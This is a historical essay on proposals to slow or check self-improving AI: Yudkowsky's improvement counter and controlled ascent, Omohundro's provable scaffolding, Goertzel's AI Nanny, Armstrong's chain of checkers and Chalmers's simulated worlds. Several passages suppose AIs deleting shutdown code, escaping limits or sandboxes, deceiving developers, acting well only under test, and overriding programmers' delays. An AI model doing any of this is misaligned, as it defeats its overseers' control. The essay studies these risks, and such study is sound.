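Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind two years later, objected in a comment on Yudkowsky's essay. He thought that solving Friendliness would take longer than building the first powerful AGI, and that anyone who tried to solve it without a concrete design would miss important things. He concluded that a project that put safety first would probably not be first to build AGI, and that its work was unlikely to affect the future. Yudkowsky replied that research on Friendliness was AGI research that had ruled out large classes of unstable designs, not work on a separate module. Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, said there was no point in reaching a bad outcome sooner.

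Both replies are good reasons for a project not to launch an unsafe machine, but neither answers Legg's point that someone else might launch one first. Carl Shulman came closer in the same discussion. He accepted that it could be right to drop some precautions to beat a more reckless rival, but warned that the argument goes wrong when people apply it in a biased way. Almost every developer can believe that its rivals are more reckless.

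Yudkowsky's decision to stop concerned his own work, and he remained doubtful about laws. Horgan's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins* quotes him as saying that he could not see how any reasonable law would delay AI for very long when computers were already everywhere. But in a DT Next profile he says that all he now wants is for the world to "turn back from super-intelligent AI", which is close to what he had called impossible in 2001.

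The example from 2001 shows how someone could support a policy that will probably fail. If going ahead carried a 95 per cent risk of extinction instead of 20 per cent, the gamble with the 85.5 per cent risk would be the better choice, even though it would be no more likely to succeed than before.

### Whether anyone expected developers to be careful

These writers recommended caution far more often than they predicted it. Butler and Joy asked people to stop and Good asked them to prepare, but that doesn't mean they expected people to do so. Muehlhauser and Salamon expressed a hope when they wrote that a controlled intelligence explosion would benefit humanity enormously "if we can achieve it".

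Vinge made the clearest predictions of haste. He thought that progress towards superhuman intelligence would continue even if every government understood the threat and was "in deadly fear" of it. He argued that each advance in automation gives an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so a country that forbids it only ensures that someone else gets it first. He thought people could still influence how the singularity began, and he suggested more work on combining human and machine abilities, for example by letting mixed teams enter chess tournaments, but he did not want anyone to cut back AI research. He also imagined that the decisive step might surprise the researchers, who would protest that they had been "just tweaking some parameters". In that case, even careful researchers would not know when to slow down.

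Yudkowsky came closest to predicting that developers would be careful, in the same 2001 chapter that rejected regulation. He wrote that he would "expect—and hope" that the projects closest to a hard take-off would be the ones deliberately trying for it, and that these would tend to be more aware of the need for Friendliness. He also expected the leading projects to have the brightest researchers. He thought that even a project in a great hurry would spend at least ten times as many programmer-hours on the rest of the AI as on making it Friendly, so a rival that ignored safety would save little work.

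This was a prediction that developers would design their machines carefully, which they could do without going slowly. It did not apply if computers became far more powerful than necessary, because developers could then produce an AI by simulated evolution instead of designing it. In that case, safety would take most of their effort, and a project that skipped it would win. Yudkowsky thought humanity might get through this with ten leading projects, "but not a hundred".

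His expectation depended on AI being built by the people who had thought most about it. That was plausible if the work stayed within a small circle of enthusiasts, such as the readers of his mailing list. Cade had instead assumed that a superhuman machine would take "a major national effort", whose staff would be hired for their skills and would answer to a government. Yudkowsky's own experience also counted against this expectation. In the 2008 essay he recalls one would-be builder of AGI who had to be persuaded that Friendliness mattered at all, and another, with a funded project, who was a creationist.

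Developers would die in a disaster along with everyone else, but this gives only those who believe in the danger a reason to be careful. Yudkowsky wrote that AGI researchers could vividly imagine a rival beating them, while the deaths of six billion people at their own hands did not seem real to them. Even a researcher who does believe in the danger may accept it on other people's behalf. He might sensibly accept a one-in-twenty chance of death for himself in return for a cure for ageing, but he would also be accepting it for billions of people who had not agreed. Bostrom saw a similar problem in physics, where checks on hazardous experiments often relied on the integrity of researchers with "a personal stake" in going ahead. He suggested a public watchdog that could commission reviews in advance.

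People might also expect slow steps if programmers wrote a seed AI by hand and understood its code, since they could read each change before allowing the next. But in 1965 Good had already predicted that the first ultraintelligent machine would probably contain "vast artificial neural circuitry", and he expected his theory to explain only part of its behaviour. A developer of such a machine might still go slowly, but would have to learn about it mainly by testing it.

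Scientists had voluntarily paused research before and then resumed it in controlled steps. In 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. Researchers largely complied. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume, with containment that matched the estimated risk of each experiment. But the experiments took place in a fairly small number of laboratories, many of which depended on public money, and a laboratory that waited a few months did not risk letting a rival take over the world.

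The Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology, published guidelines for that field before anyone had built the machines they covered. One guideline asks designers to encrypt the blueprint inside any self-replicating device, so that a copying error scrambles it and the faulty copy cannot reproduce. Yudkowsky agreed that an inspector could check this fairly easily, but doubted that anyone could write a rule for Friendly AI that was as easy to check. The guidelines are weaker evidence of restraint than Asilomar, because nobody had to give up an experiment to follow them.

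In 2009 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main professional society, convened a panel at Asilomar on the long-term future of AI. The panel recommended more research on how to understand and verify the behaviour of complex systems, but its members were generally sceptical that an intelligence explosion would happen. Researchers who doubted that there was a dangerous threshold had little reason to plan a slow approach to it.

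Muehlhauser, then the director of MIRI, asked in 2013 whether the world's elites would handle the creation of AI "just fine" without special efforts by people like Bostrom and Yudkowsky. He left the question open. He saw some reason for hope, since there might be visible signs before AI arrived and governments had taken effective action to track dangerous asteroids. But he noted that elites had handled the 2008 financial crisis and climate change badly, that AI might arrive suddenly, and that many people who had believed AI was just around the corner had not taken its safety very seriously.

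## Yudkowsky's plan for a machine that pauses to be checked

Yudkowsky didn't trust governments to slow AI down, but in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* he proposed a way for a machine to slow itself. Under *controlled ascent*, which he summed up as "Slow down and ask for directions", an AI that becomes able to improve itself very rapidly puts off further improvement until its programmers have caught up. The simplest version is a counter, which any competent programmer could write, that can shut the program down, while the more ambitious version is an AI that accepts the reasons for waiting.

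### Why safety work could fall behind

According to Yudkowsky, the point at which a hard take-off becomes possible depends on how much computing power an AI has and how good it is at rewriting its own code, not on how much work anyone has done on its goals. A team could therefore reach that point before finishing, or even starting, its safety work.

He expected this problem to get worse the longer AI took to develop, because the hardware overhang would grow. On more powerful computers, even a clumsy program could start to rewrite itself, and once it became good at this, it would have computing power to spare. The take-off could begin while the AI was still fairly unintelligent, and it would go faster and further.

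Yudkowsky advised designers to assume that an AI might become superintelligent within weeks or hours, without human input. Most of his document is about goals that would survive such a rise. Controlled ascent is a backup in case the work on those goals is unfinished when the rise begins. He called the counter "only a makeshift safeguard" and wrote that he would be "dreadfully, dreadfully nervous" during a controlled ascent.

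### Eurisko and the atmosphere

His example of a project with no such safeguard was Eurisko, which Lenat wrote in the early 1980s. Eurisko used heuristics, or rules of thumb, and could improve them and create new ones. According to the LessWrong post *Let's reimplement EURISKO!*, it reportedly became world champion at a wargame and designed good integrated circuits. Lenat never released the source code, and according to the post, his introductory paper leaves programmers mystified about how Eurisko worked.

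Yudkowsky thought Lenat took "a real (albeit tiny) risk" when he first ran Eurisko, because no program of its kind had existed before. If it had taken off, nothing in its design would have made it friendly to people. The only safeguard was that a hard take-off happened to be impossible, and as far as Yudkowsky knew, nobody had considered the question.

He contrasted this with the Manhattan Project. Before the Trinity test of the first atomic bomb in July 1945, its physicists considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and Yudkowsky reports that they "allegedly" put the probability at three in a million. With about 2.3 billion people alive, a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone meant about 7,000 expected deaths, easily enough to justify a calculation. He cites a 1946 report by Konopinski, Marvin and Teller which showed that the atmosphere could not sustain such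 a reaction, but it dates from the year after the test, so it does not show how sure the physicists were beforehand.

The comparison supports Yudkowsky's view that developers should investigate even a very small risk of catastrophe. But the physicists could calculate how much energy a reaction in the air would release and how quickly that energy would escape, while Lenat had no such theory. When Eurisko stalled, people learned that it was below the threshold for a take-off, but not where the threshold was. A developer who can't predict a take-off needs a safeguard that doesn't depend on predicting one.

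### Counting improvements

Yudkowsky imagined a program like Eurisko with a counter that goes up by one whenever the program creates or improves a heuristic, successfully adjusts a parameter or makes a discovery. The counter rises by 1,000 on an average day. In the simplest version, if it rises by 50,000 within 24 hours, the program alerts its programmers, saves its state and shuts down.

A more general version counts the improvements made since the programmers last checked, however long ago that was. They press a switch to validate everything up to half an hour earlier, and those improvements no longer count towards the limit of 50,000. If they do this at the end of every working day, an ordinary program never comes near the limit. If they all take a two-week holiday, the total reaches only 14,000 at the normal rate, but a program that sped up while they were away would stop and wait for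 them. They can also let a fast program continue while they watch it. At 10,000 improvements an hour, they would have to validate at least once every five hours.

Yudkowsky thought an immediate shutdown was too extreme, so he spread the response over several thresholds.

| Unvalidated improvements | Response |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | The program sends its programmers an early alert |
| 50,000 | It stops trying to improve itself, stays on and calls the programmers |
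| 51,000 | It saves its state and shuts down |
| 51,050 | Separate emergency code shuts it down if it is still running |

The gap between 50,000 and 51,000 improvements allows for learning that continues automatically after the program stops trying to improve. If this learning added five improvements an hour, the programmers would have 200 hours to arrive before the shutdown. A program with some understanding of its own goals would hold the responses at 50,000 and 51,000 as goals. The emergency code at 51,050 would work whatever the program's goals were.

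Yudkowsky expected almost every alert to be a false alarm, caused by a brief burst of progress. He still thought the programmers should be present for such a burst, and that a program left running overnight should not be unrecognisable in the morning. They could also use the halt to make coordinated changes without the program altering itself at the same time. Because the counter took little effort to add and was useful in these other ways, he recommended it for every recursively self-improving system, including those nobody expected to become generally intelligent.

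### A worked case

Suppose the programmers validate everything at 6 p.m. and go home. The program makes 42 improvements in the next hour, which is its normal rate, but then 84 in the second hour and 168 in the third, and its output continues to double every hour. After n hours the total is 42(2^n − 1), so it reaches a threshold N when

n = log₂(1 + N/42)

The early alert goes out after 7.9 hours, just before 2 a.m. The program reaches 50,000 improvements after about 10.2 hours, at 4:13 a.m., and stops improving itself. By then it has done fifty days' work at the normal rate. With no limit, it would have made about 1.4 million by 9 a.m., almost four years' work.

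By the time of the halt, the program is making nearly ten improvements a second. If the halt fails, it reaches 51,000 improvements in another 1 minute 43 seconds, and 51,050 about five seconds later. No programmer could get to the office in that time, so the shutdowns have to be automatic. The early alert comes more than two hours before the halt, which is probably long enough for someone to wake up and drive in.

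Yudkowsky wanted the program to check the total after every improvement, because a fast machine could make a great many improvements in an hour. In this case, with hourly checks, the program would count 42,966 improvements at 4 a.m. and continue, then count 85,974 at 5 a.m.

If the output doubled every minute instead of every hour, starting with 42 improvements in the first minute, the program would reach 50,000 after 10.2 minutes. The alert would come only 2 minutes 19 seconds earlier. The programmers could no longer intervene before the halt, but the program would still stop after making 50,000 improvements since their last check. The counter limits how much the program can change between checks, so it is useful even when nobody knows how fast the program will change.

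### Giving the machine a reason to wait

A primitive program would not evaluate the counter. A more capable one might find unexplained code that switches off self-improvement, assume it was a bug and delete it. Or it might notice that something had shut it down for eight hours and decide that this was bad. Yudkowsky concluded that once an AI can understand its own code, it needs to agree with its safeguards.

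In his design, the AI values self-improvement only because it expects to become better at benefiting people. Its programmers would tell it that too much improvement without outside guidance could have the opposite effect. For example, he suggested that each further improvement might be worth +1,000 to the AI below the 50,000 threshold, −100 between 50,000 and 51,000, and −10,000 above 51,000.

Suppose the AI can write a report for its programmers that is worth +300 and will also teach it something that counts as one improvement. Below 50,000 improvements, the task is worth 1,300. Between the two thresholds it is worth 200, so the AI still does it, but it stops doing anything whose only purpose is to improve itself. Above 51,000 the task is worth −9,700 and the AI goes into stasis. The penalties apply only to further improvements, so the AI has no reason to undo the ones it has already made.

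Yudkowsky argued that a young AI with good goals would accept this because it would want the same safeguard in any other new, untested AI. Suppose it thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that its goals contain a serious mistake. A pause loses 1 unit if the goals are sound and prevents a loss of 100 if they are not, so pausing gains 9.1 units on average. An AI whose goals had already gone wrong might reject this reasoning. Yudkowsky therefore wanted the AI to help set up safeguards that a later, faulty version of itself could not defeat. For example, it might write a readable record of its thoughts to storage it could not alter, so that any plan to hide something would be on record before the AI carried it out.

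Yudkowsky also acknowledged that an AI able to work out for itself why controlled ascent was needed would probably have good enough goals to survive a fast rise anyway. The safeguard would be of little use unless other AIs could also accept the reasons for waiting. He answered that accepting a reason takes less understanding than discovering it. The AI would only have to know that it could be mistaken and treat what its programmers told it as evidence about what its goals should be. This is plausible while the AI is less capable than its programmers, but less so as its judgement overtakes theirs.

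Seven years later, in *Ethical Injunctions* (2008), Yudkowsky returned to the problem and imagined an AI with a rule to carry out a controlled shutdown if it ever decided that deceiving its programmers was the right thing to do. The shutdown would have to be automatic, because an AI with damaged goals would probably decide against it if it could reconsider. This rule could catch a machine that went wrong long before its 50,000th improvement, but only if something inside the machine reliably recognised the decision to deceive. He admitted that he had not worked out the mathematics and that "for now it's only a dream". He thought an ad hoc patch would not be enough for a machine that could rewrite itself.

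### Limits of the plan

The counter gives every improvement the same weight, regardless of its effect. Yudkowsky conceded that it would miss a program that became generally intelligent within its first 50,000 improvements, or one that made a few excellent improvements instead of many small ones. Weighting each improvement by its effect would require a good measure of intelligence. In *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI and their Implications for AI Safety*, Turchin (2018) lists this measurement problem as one of the intrinsic difficulties of recursive self-improvement. He also points out that a system can improve its hardware as well as its learning, code and goals. A program that moved to a computer a hundred times faster would gain a great deal without increasing Yudkowsky's count.

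Programmers also can't tell from the count whether the changes are altering the AI's goals. In a later summary of his views, *What I Think, If Not Why*, Yudkowsky adds that any such shift becomes permanent once the AI is intelligent enough to control its own development. Programmers would have to notice the shift when they validated the changes.

They might have very little time to do so. At 1,000 improvements a day, a team of ten working eight hours could spend just under five minutes of one person's time on each. At 10,000 an hour, it could spend 3.6 seconds. At that rate, pressing the switch can only mean that the program as a whole still looked all right. After a few dozen false alarms, people might also press it out of habit.

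Yudkowsky thought that programmers using controlled ascent could ask for a delay but probably couldn't justify a permanent one to an AI with any reasonable goals, because waiting makes sense only while they still have tests to run or mistakes to correct. If the AI decided that they were delaying only out of fear, it would go ahead. He also expected an AI in a hard take-off eventually to cross what he called the *Bayesian Boundary*, beyond which it could predict everything its programmers would say. It would then learn nothing new by asking them, and would act on the advice it expected them to give for good reasons. He thought an AI would not share the human bias towards overestimating oneself, and that it could wait a little longer to be sure. But its programmers would have no independent way to check whether it had crossed the boundary.

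The people doing the checking would also be few. Yudkowsky feared that news of a hard take-off would cause a worldwide panic, which could shorten the time available. He wanted any project in a hard take-off to call an adviser whom his institute hoped to hire, and the adviser to tell nobody else, not even Yudkowsky. He also opposed regulation, so nothing would have obliged a project to install the counter. Hibbard (2003), in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, called the institute's failure to recognise the importance of politics in creating safe AI "a fundamental error".

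### One step in advance

Yudkowsky accepted that companies would spend less on safety than his own non-profit institute. A company also has to sell its products, and he noted that nobody wants a data-mining program that argues with the chief executive about layoffs. He did not think any commercial system in 2001 was likely to threaten humanity, but he wanted companies to build systems they could later make safe without starting again.

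For a company that seriously believed its AI might surpass humans, he recommended a "one step in advance" rule. Developers should add each structural safeguard one stage before the AI becomes capable enough to need it. His main stages were roughly these:

| Once the AI can | It should already |
|---|---|
| Resist changes to its goals | Treat those goals as possibly wrong, and its programmers' statements as evidence about them |
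| Doubt its whole moral outlook | Know that its goals came from fallible people whose mistakes it should correct |
| Reason about almost any subject | Understand the principles behind its goals, and have shown in tests that it can correct errors in them |

The order matters because an AI that can protect its goals may resist later correction. Yudkowsky accepted that companies could do only the 10 per cent of the work on the moral content of those goals that brings 90 per cent of the benefit. He thought his own institute should also do the rest and stay at least two steps ahead.

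Like later company policies on when to pause, the rule ties safety work to what a system can do. This makes it more useful than a fixed date when nobody knows how fast progress will be. But it works only if developers can tell which stage comes next and the AI stays at each stage long enough for them to prepare for the following one. In a hard take-off, an AI might pass through two stages overnight. Yudkowsky admitted that a company following the rule would then have "a lot of work to do". He thought a short pause might not be enough, and the company might have to accept the social risks of a long one.

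### Why the count does not fit neural networks

The counter was designed for a program like Eurisko, which changes itself through separate edits. Current AI systems are mostly neural networks, whose abilities depend on billions of numbers called weights. Each step of training usually adjusts all or nearly all of these weights slightly, and a large training run can take a hundred thousand steps or more. If every step counted as an improvement, the counter would stop an ordinary run partway through, but if the whole run counted as one, a developer could train a far more capable system and add only one to the total.

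Programmers can read a new heuristic and ask what it is for, but they cannot do the same with a small change to a billion weights. They can test how the network behaves afterwards, and researchers have partly worked out what some groups of weights do, but neither amounts to reviewing the edit. Programmers also could not enter the values of +1000 and −100, because a network has no list of goals. Developers could train it to stop when asked, but they would then have to find out from its behaviour whether it accepted the reason for stopping or had only learned to stop in situations like those in training.

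Yudkowsky considered systems of this kind in 2001. He warned designers not to rely on observing an AI's thinking, since it might hide harmful thoughts. He also warned them not to count on AIs being "self-opaque neural nets" that lack the skill to rewrite their own goals completely. Today's networks are largely opaque to their developers, as he feared. They are also largely opaque to themselves, which he thought too optimistic to assume, so it is hard for a network to improve itself by editing its weights directly.

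A network can still contribute to its successor by writing the software that trains the successor. Its changes to that software are separate and readable, so developers could count them and require a person to approve each batch. But a three-line change might have no effect or might make the next model much more capable, and the developers may not find out which until they have trained that model.

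## Plans to build in tested stages

Yudkowsky's counter would limit how much one machine could change between checks. Other writers wanted to reach superintelligence through a series of separate systems, examining each one before anyone built the next. They disagreed about what should be required before the next step. Omohundro wanted a mathematical proof of safety, Goertzel and Chalmers wanted people to watch how early systems behaved, and the mathematician Stuart Armstrong wanted approval from a slightly weaker machine that people already trusted. Vinge suggested starting with people and amplifying their intelligence.

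### Omohundro's scaffolding

Omohundro (2013), in *The Safe-AI Scaffolding Strategy is a positive way forward*, argues that people will probably need powerful AI to design defences against harmful AI. He compares this dilemma to building a stone arch, which is unstable until it is complete. Ancient builders put up a wooden form, laid the stones over it and removed the wood once the arch could stand. In his plan, limited systems with proofs of safety serve as the wooden form. They help people build more powerful successors and prove that those successors are safe.

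The roadmap in Omohundro's *Design Principles for Safe AGI* (2011) calls these systems S₁, S₂, S₃ and so on. S₁ runs on ordinary hardware under tight limits. People use it to design S₂, which has fewer limits but stronger guarantees, along with better hardware for S₂ to run on. He lists five properties to prove about a program:

- It runs only on specified hardware.
- It uses only specified resources.
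- It shuts down reliably in specified conditions.
- It improves itself only in specified ways.
- It starts no other computation that would break these rules.

The last property closes a loophole that Sotala and Yampolskiy warn about, where an AGI with a built-in reluctance to improve itself quickly might create a copy of itself without that reluctance.

In principle, developers could prove such limits for a system with any goals. But a system that wanted to break the limits would look for situations that the developers' model described wrongly. Omohundro (2013), in *We can build safe systems using mathematical proof*, therefore wants developers to also choose goals that favour obeying the limits. He thinks proofs would still be needed, because the system might understand a rule differently from the people who wrote it, or might want to obey it but fail to find a way.

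### Two stages in detail

Suppose S₁ is a chip-design program on an isolated server with 64 processors and a terabyte of storage. Its developers write a formal model of the processors, the machine language and the operating system. Within that model, they prove that the program never uses other processors or storage, changes nothing in its own code except its search rules, and stops after 30 days. As a fallback, the program shuts down if the temperature or voltage leaves a narrow range.

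S₁ spends its 30 days designing a processor that is easy to model and a program, S₂, to run on it. S₂ may rewrite more of its own code and can operate a robot arm in a sealed laboratory. S₁ also supplies a proof that S₂ will stay within its new limits. A separate program checks every line of the proof and would reject it if S₁ had made a mistake or tried to cheat, so the developers do not have to trust S₁. Omohundro points out that proof checkers are short enough for people to inspect by hand.

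| System | What the developers have proved | What they only assume |
|---|---|---|
| S₁ | It stays within its processors and storage | The real hardware behaves like the model |
| S₁ | It stops after 30 days | Nothing it produces before then causes harm later |
| S₂ | It obeys its limits on the new processor | The factory made the processor exactly as designed |
| S₂ | Its commands to the arm stay within a set range | The model covers everything the arm can affect |

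The safety of S₁ does not have to carry over to S₂, because S₂ has its own proof. The developers rely instead on the checker, new models of the hardware and the laboratory, and their own choice of properties to prove.

Omohundro gives real examples of how such assumptions fail. Researchers extracted a secret decryption key from a virtual machine, a simulated computer that was supposedly isolated from theirs, by using traces it left in the instruction cache of the processor both machines shared. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of Unix, described how to alter a compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions, so that it added a back door to Unix and copied the alteration into later versions of itself. Someone could prove the source code of both Unix and the compiler correct and still miss the back door. Omohundro concludes that developers need proofs at every level, from the hardware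 up.

Even then, they can give only probabilities for physical equipment, since a cosmic ray might flip a bit in memory. The Univac I, an early computer, guarded against faults by doing every calculation on two arithmetic units and comparing the results. If each unit independently makes one error in a million operations, both will fail on the same operation about once in a trillion. That figure would be wrong if both units shared a design fault, and a system trying to escape its limits would have a reason to look for one.

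Omohundro also wants S₁ to help model human values and design a "global immune system" against harmful machines. A checker is much less useful here, because nobody has stated formally what would make a model of human values correct. Sotala and Yampolskiy think it might be impossible to prove that a change to an AGI's code preserves its respect for human values. They still recommend trying, because they see no other way to be highly confident that a system is safe.

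They also describe two designs that apply a similar condition within a single machine. A *Gödel machine* may rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the change will further its goals. Goertzel's *GOLEM* design makes only those changes that it predicts will serve its original goal better, and otherwise stops acting. Both machines would preserve their goals even if those goals were mistaken.

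### Goertzel's early machines and AI Nanny

Goertzel thought people would learn how to make AGI safe mainly by building early versions and studying them, and that they should settle on a policy afterwards. *Safe Baby AGI* (Bieger et al., 2015) likewise argues that people can't say much about how an AGI will behave until they have one to study. The researchers running the experiments would decide when they had learned enough. Studying a real machine has an advantage over theorising about one nobody has seen, but the plan depends on the first machine staying weak long enough for researchers to study it.

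In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, Goertzel (2011) proposed a more ambitious intermediate system, an "AI Nanny" that would hold back the singularity while people worked out how to make it go well. It would be more intelligent than humans and have access to worldwide surveillance and a vast number of robots. It would prevent people from developing technologies that threatened its mission, and help to end disease, involuntary death and scarcity. Its designers would give it strong inhibitions against changing its goals, quickly increasing its own intelligence or doing anything that a large majority of people would oppose if they knew about it. It would have to hand over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years, a figure Goertzel admits is somewhat arbitrary.

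His case rests on five premises:

1. Nobody can practicably halt the advance of technology.
2. As technology advances, small groups can do more damage with less skill and money.
3. People will become less able to monitor dangerous technologies and stop them in time.
4. An AI Nanny would be much easier to build than a technology that could reliably bring about a good singularity.
5. Permanent or very long limits on new technology are undesirable.

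Critics mainly attacked the fourth. According to *Nanny AI*, a wiki entry on the proposal, Muehlhauser and Salamon thought that a safe nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of Friendly AI. Nesov commented on *LINK*, a post by Althaus (2011), that an AI Nanny seemed even harder to build than a Friendly AI, because the same dangers applied and it also had to carry out a specific wish.

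Goertzel found this "wholly implausible", since it must be harder to keep a machine's goals fixed while it redesigns itself without limit than while it barely changes. He is probably right about stability. But people would also have to choose the right goals, and a machine with an army of robots would be hard to correct if they chose wrongly. Goertzel admits that the machine might misunderstand even its instruction to stay open to having misunderstood.

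The nanny would also be a large step. Goertzel describes it as somewhat above the human level, "but not too dramatically so", but then suggests a gap like the one between humans and apes. He also assumes an AGI with explicitly written goals, such as his own OpenCog design, and accepts that the job might be harder with a close copy of the brain whose workings its designers barely understood. Today's neural networks are closer to the second case.

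Either one party would install the nanny without asking anyone else, or the most powerful governments would have to cooperate far more than they did in 2011. Goertzel thought people should get a feel for the machine before giving it too much power. However, a nanny in a laboratory would have no robot army and no world to run, so a test there could not show how it would behave with both. In his later journal article, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, he considers a version that would prevent the singularity for ever. That would remove the need for a safe handover, but it conflicts with his fifth premise.

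### Armstrong's chain

In *Chaining God*, Armstrong (2008) proposed a way for people to guide a machine far beyond their understanding. They would start with an AGI simple enough for them to understand and trust. It would check whether a slightly more capable AGI was trustworthy, and that AGI would check the next, up to what he called a "GodAI". The GodAI would work out the likely consequences of different moral systems, and people would judge whether the results were acceptable. Armstrong thought people were hopeless at predicting such consequences but good at judging them. In a seminar abstract, he described the plan as reducing the hard problem of friendliness to the somewhat easier problem of trust.

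*AGI Chaining*, by TerminalAwareness, Kaj_Sotala and Alex_Altair, lists his rules for handling failures. If any AGI in the chain reports that it or another AGI is untrustworthy, people collect diagnostic information and start again from the beginning. They also start again if the chain passes its checks but behaves badly. If the chain refuses to shut down and can enforce its refusal, they can only negotiate. If the chain breaks without anyone noticing, humanity is probably doomed.

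A longer chain allows smaller steps, which should be easier to check, but it also has more links that can fail. Suppose the last AGI must be a thousand times as capable as the first, and each check has a 1 per cent chance of letting a bad successor through. If every AGI is twice as capable as its predecessor, the chain needs ten links and fails about 10 per cent of the time. If each is only 10 per cent more capable, it needs 73 links and fails about 52 per cent of the time. The smaller steps are safer overall only if they reduce the risk at each link to less than about 0.14 per cent.

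These figures are based on the assumption that the failures are independent. In practice, an AGI that helped design its successor might share its blind spots, and one bad machine in the chain could approve every bad machine above it. *High-level hopes for AI alignment* describes a looser arrangement in which several AI systems criticise and supervise one another. It compares people to an eight-year-old who has to hire someone to run a company and gets the candidates to evaluate each other. This works better than a single line of checkers if the AI systems make different mistakes, but not if they have all learned the same way of fooling people.

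### Chalmers's simulated worlds

In a 2009 talk, Chalmers proposed creating AI inside a simulated world that people would build and monitor. According to *The Leakproof Singularity* (2009), a report of the talk, he thought simulated evolution was the most promising way to get machines beyond the human level, so a fast virtual environment was both the most likely place for this to happen and the safest. People would let nothing in the simulation reveal the outside world, a rule he called "no red pills" after the pill in *The Matrix* that shows the hero he is living in a simulation. They could then see how the machines treated one another before deciding whether to let any of them affect the real world.

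A machine that did not know anyone was watching would have no reason to behave differently for observers. But Vinge's objection to confinement still applies, because people would want to act on what they learned from the machine. If they let it out, it would meet real people and computers for the first time. Chalmers later accepted that a virtual world almost certainly could not confine a superintelligence that wanted to escape. His method is therefore more useful for rejecting early machines that behave badly than for approving one that is already superintelligent.

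### Vinge's amplified humans

Vinge hoped to use *intelligence amplification* to influence how the singularity began. This means making humans more capable with computers, networks and perhaps biology. He expected it to be easier than building a mind from nothing, because people could extend human intelligence without first understanding it. He guessed that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could already get top marks on any written intelligence test.

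Amplification could proceed in small steps, and users could report what had changed at each one. But Vinge set no test that a step had to pass, and the people who built and bought the tools would decide how far to go. He also saw a danger in amplifying individuals, because humans evolved to treat competition as deadly, and he thought a machine built from scratch might turn out kinder than an enhanced person.

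The human part of a combined mind might also come to contribute almost nothing as computers improve. Goertzel reports an argument by the AI researcher Hugo de Garis that a grain of sand could, in principle, compute far more than all of humanity does now. If computers came anywhere near that limit, the later steps would produce something much more like an AI than the partnership tested in the early steps, in which a human made the decisions.

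### Whether evidence carries over

If an AI behaves well in all of a thousand test situations, and these are a random sample of those it will meet in use, its developers can be about 95 per cent confident that it will fail in fewer than 0.3 per cent of the situations it meets. The result does not support the same estimate for a more capable successor, or for kinds of situation that the tests left out.

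A good safety record may also not apply to a later version with new abilities. If an AI stays on its server only because it cannot find a way off, developers cannot tell from its record whether the next version, which may be able to escape, would choose to stay. They learn more from an AI that knows how to escape and chooses not to, provided it does not know it is being tested.

Sotala and Yampolskiy say that rewarding an AGI for good behaviour may make it behave correctly in tests without guaranteeing that it will do so elsewhere. In an example they cite from Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom, an AGI might believe that it is acceptable to kill someone painlessly for some other benefit if the person would die within a microsecond anyway. That rule would hardly ever matter in a weak machine, but it would matter a great deal in one that could redefine a thousand years as a second.

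Bad test results from one version of an AI are stronger evidence about the next version than good results are. If an AI deceives its developers and they do not know how to correct the cause, they should expect a more capable version built by the same method to deceive them too, probably more skilfully. Developers can also reuse their methods of finding faults, although a stronger system may have faults that those methods miss. Earlier systems can also persuade people that the danger is real. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, the philosopher Toby Ord expects that if progress is gradual, people close to the threshold will be able to see the danger in existing systems without having to extrapolate.

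### The later case for proofs

A proof does not depend on extrapolating from past behaviour. In *Provably safe systems* (2023), Omohundro and the physicist Max Tegmark argue that even the most intelligent machine cannot prove a mathematical falsehood or do what is provably impossible. People could therefore demand a proof of safety from an AI they neither understood nor trusted, and check the proof on cheap, reliable hardware. This is a good answer to the worry that a weaker checker will miss what a stronger system does, as long as the proof covers everything that matters.

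Their plan also tries to deal with neural networks. *Provably Safe AI* (2023) proposes that developers first specify the safety properties that every AI must have and build trustworthy AIs that can find and verify proofs. They would then train powerful neural networks, translate what the networks have learned into more transparent software, and have the trustworthy AIs prove that this software has the required properties. The translation relies on *mechanistic interpretability*, the study of how the parts of a network produce its behaviour, and nobody yet knows how to translate a whole large model.

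AI has quickly become better at writing proofs. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark reports that AI's success rate at proving that existing code met its specification rose from 68 to 96 per cent in a year. In the harder task of *vericoding*, people write only the specification, and AI produces both the code and the proof. AI succeeded on 82 per cent of vericoding problems in the programming language Dafny, 44 per cent in Rust and 27 per cent in Lean. Failures are fairly harmless because the checker, which needs only about 300 lines of Python, rejects any code without a valid proof. An error in the specification is worse because the code can then pass the check and still do the wrong thing.

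Proofs about the physical world also need an accurate model of it. Developers can specify that a program must sort a list correctly, but specifying that a new molecule must not harm anyone, and modeling every body it might enter, is much harder. They might start with checkable versions of rules that people already follow, such as those for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Such rules would limit known dangers but wouldn't rule out harms nobody had thought to include. Ordinary computers are also unreliable. Omohundro, in *Formal Methods for AI Safety* (2015), called the world's technological infrastructure "woefully buggy, insecure, and sloppy", and much of it would have to be replaced before the guarantees he and Tegmark propose meant much.

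### The cost of waiting

Every one of these plans takes time, and people die while they wait for whatever benefits superintelligence might bring. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, puts the current toll at 170,000 deaths a day from all causes. He compares humanity to a heart patient who must choose when to have risky surgery. In his simplest calculation, people have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence and 1,400 with it. If launching it has a probability x of killing everyone at once, it raises their life expectancy when

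(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97 per cent. This compares launching immediately with never launching at all. If waiting makes superintelligence safer, the best choice may be to wait, and Bostrom finds that the best delay is usually no more than a few years unless the initial risk is very high and safety improves slowly.

He thinks waiting is most valuable after AGI exists but before anyone deploys it widely, because researchers could then study the real system and use it to help with safety work. He assumes very rapid safety progress for some weeks or months, fast progress for about another year, and slower progress after that. In many of his scenarios, it is best to develop AGI quickly and then pause for a few months or years, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This gives some support to Goertzel's idea of learning from early machines, but the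 model assumes the burst of safety progress, which also requires researchers to keep the system contained while they study it.

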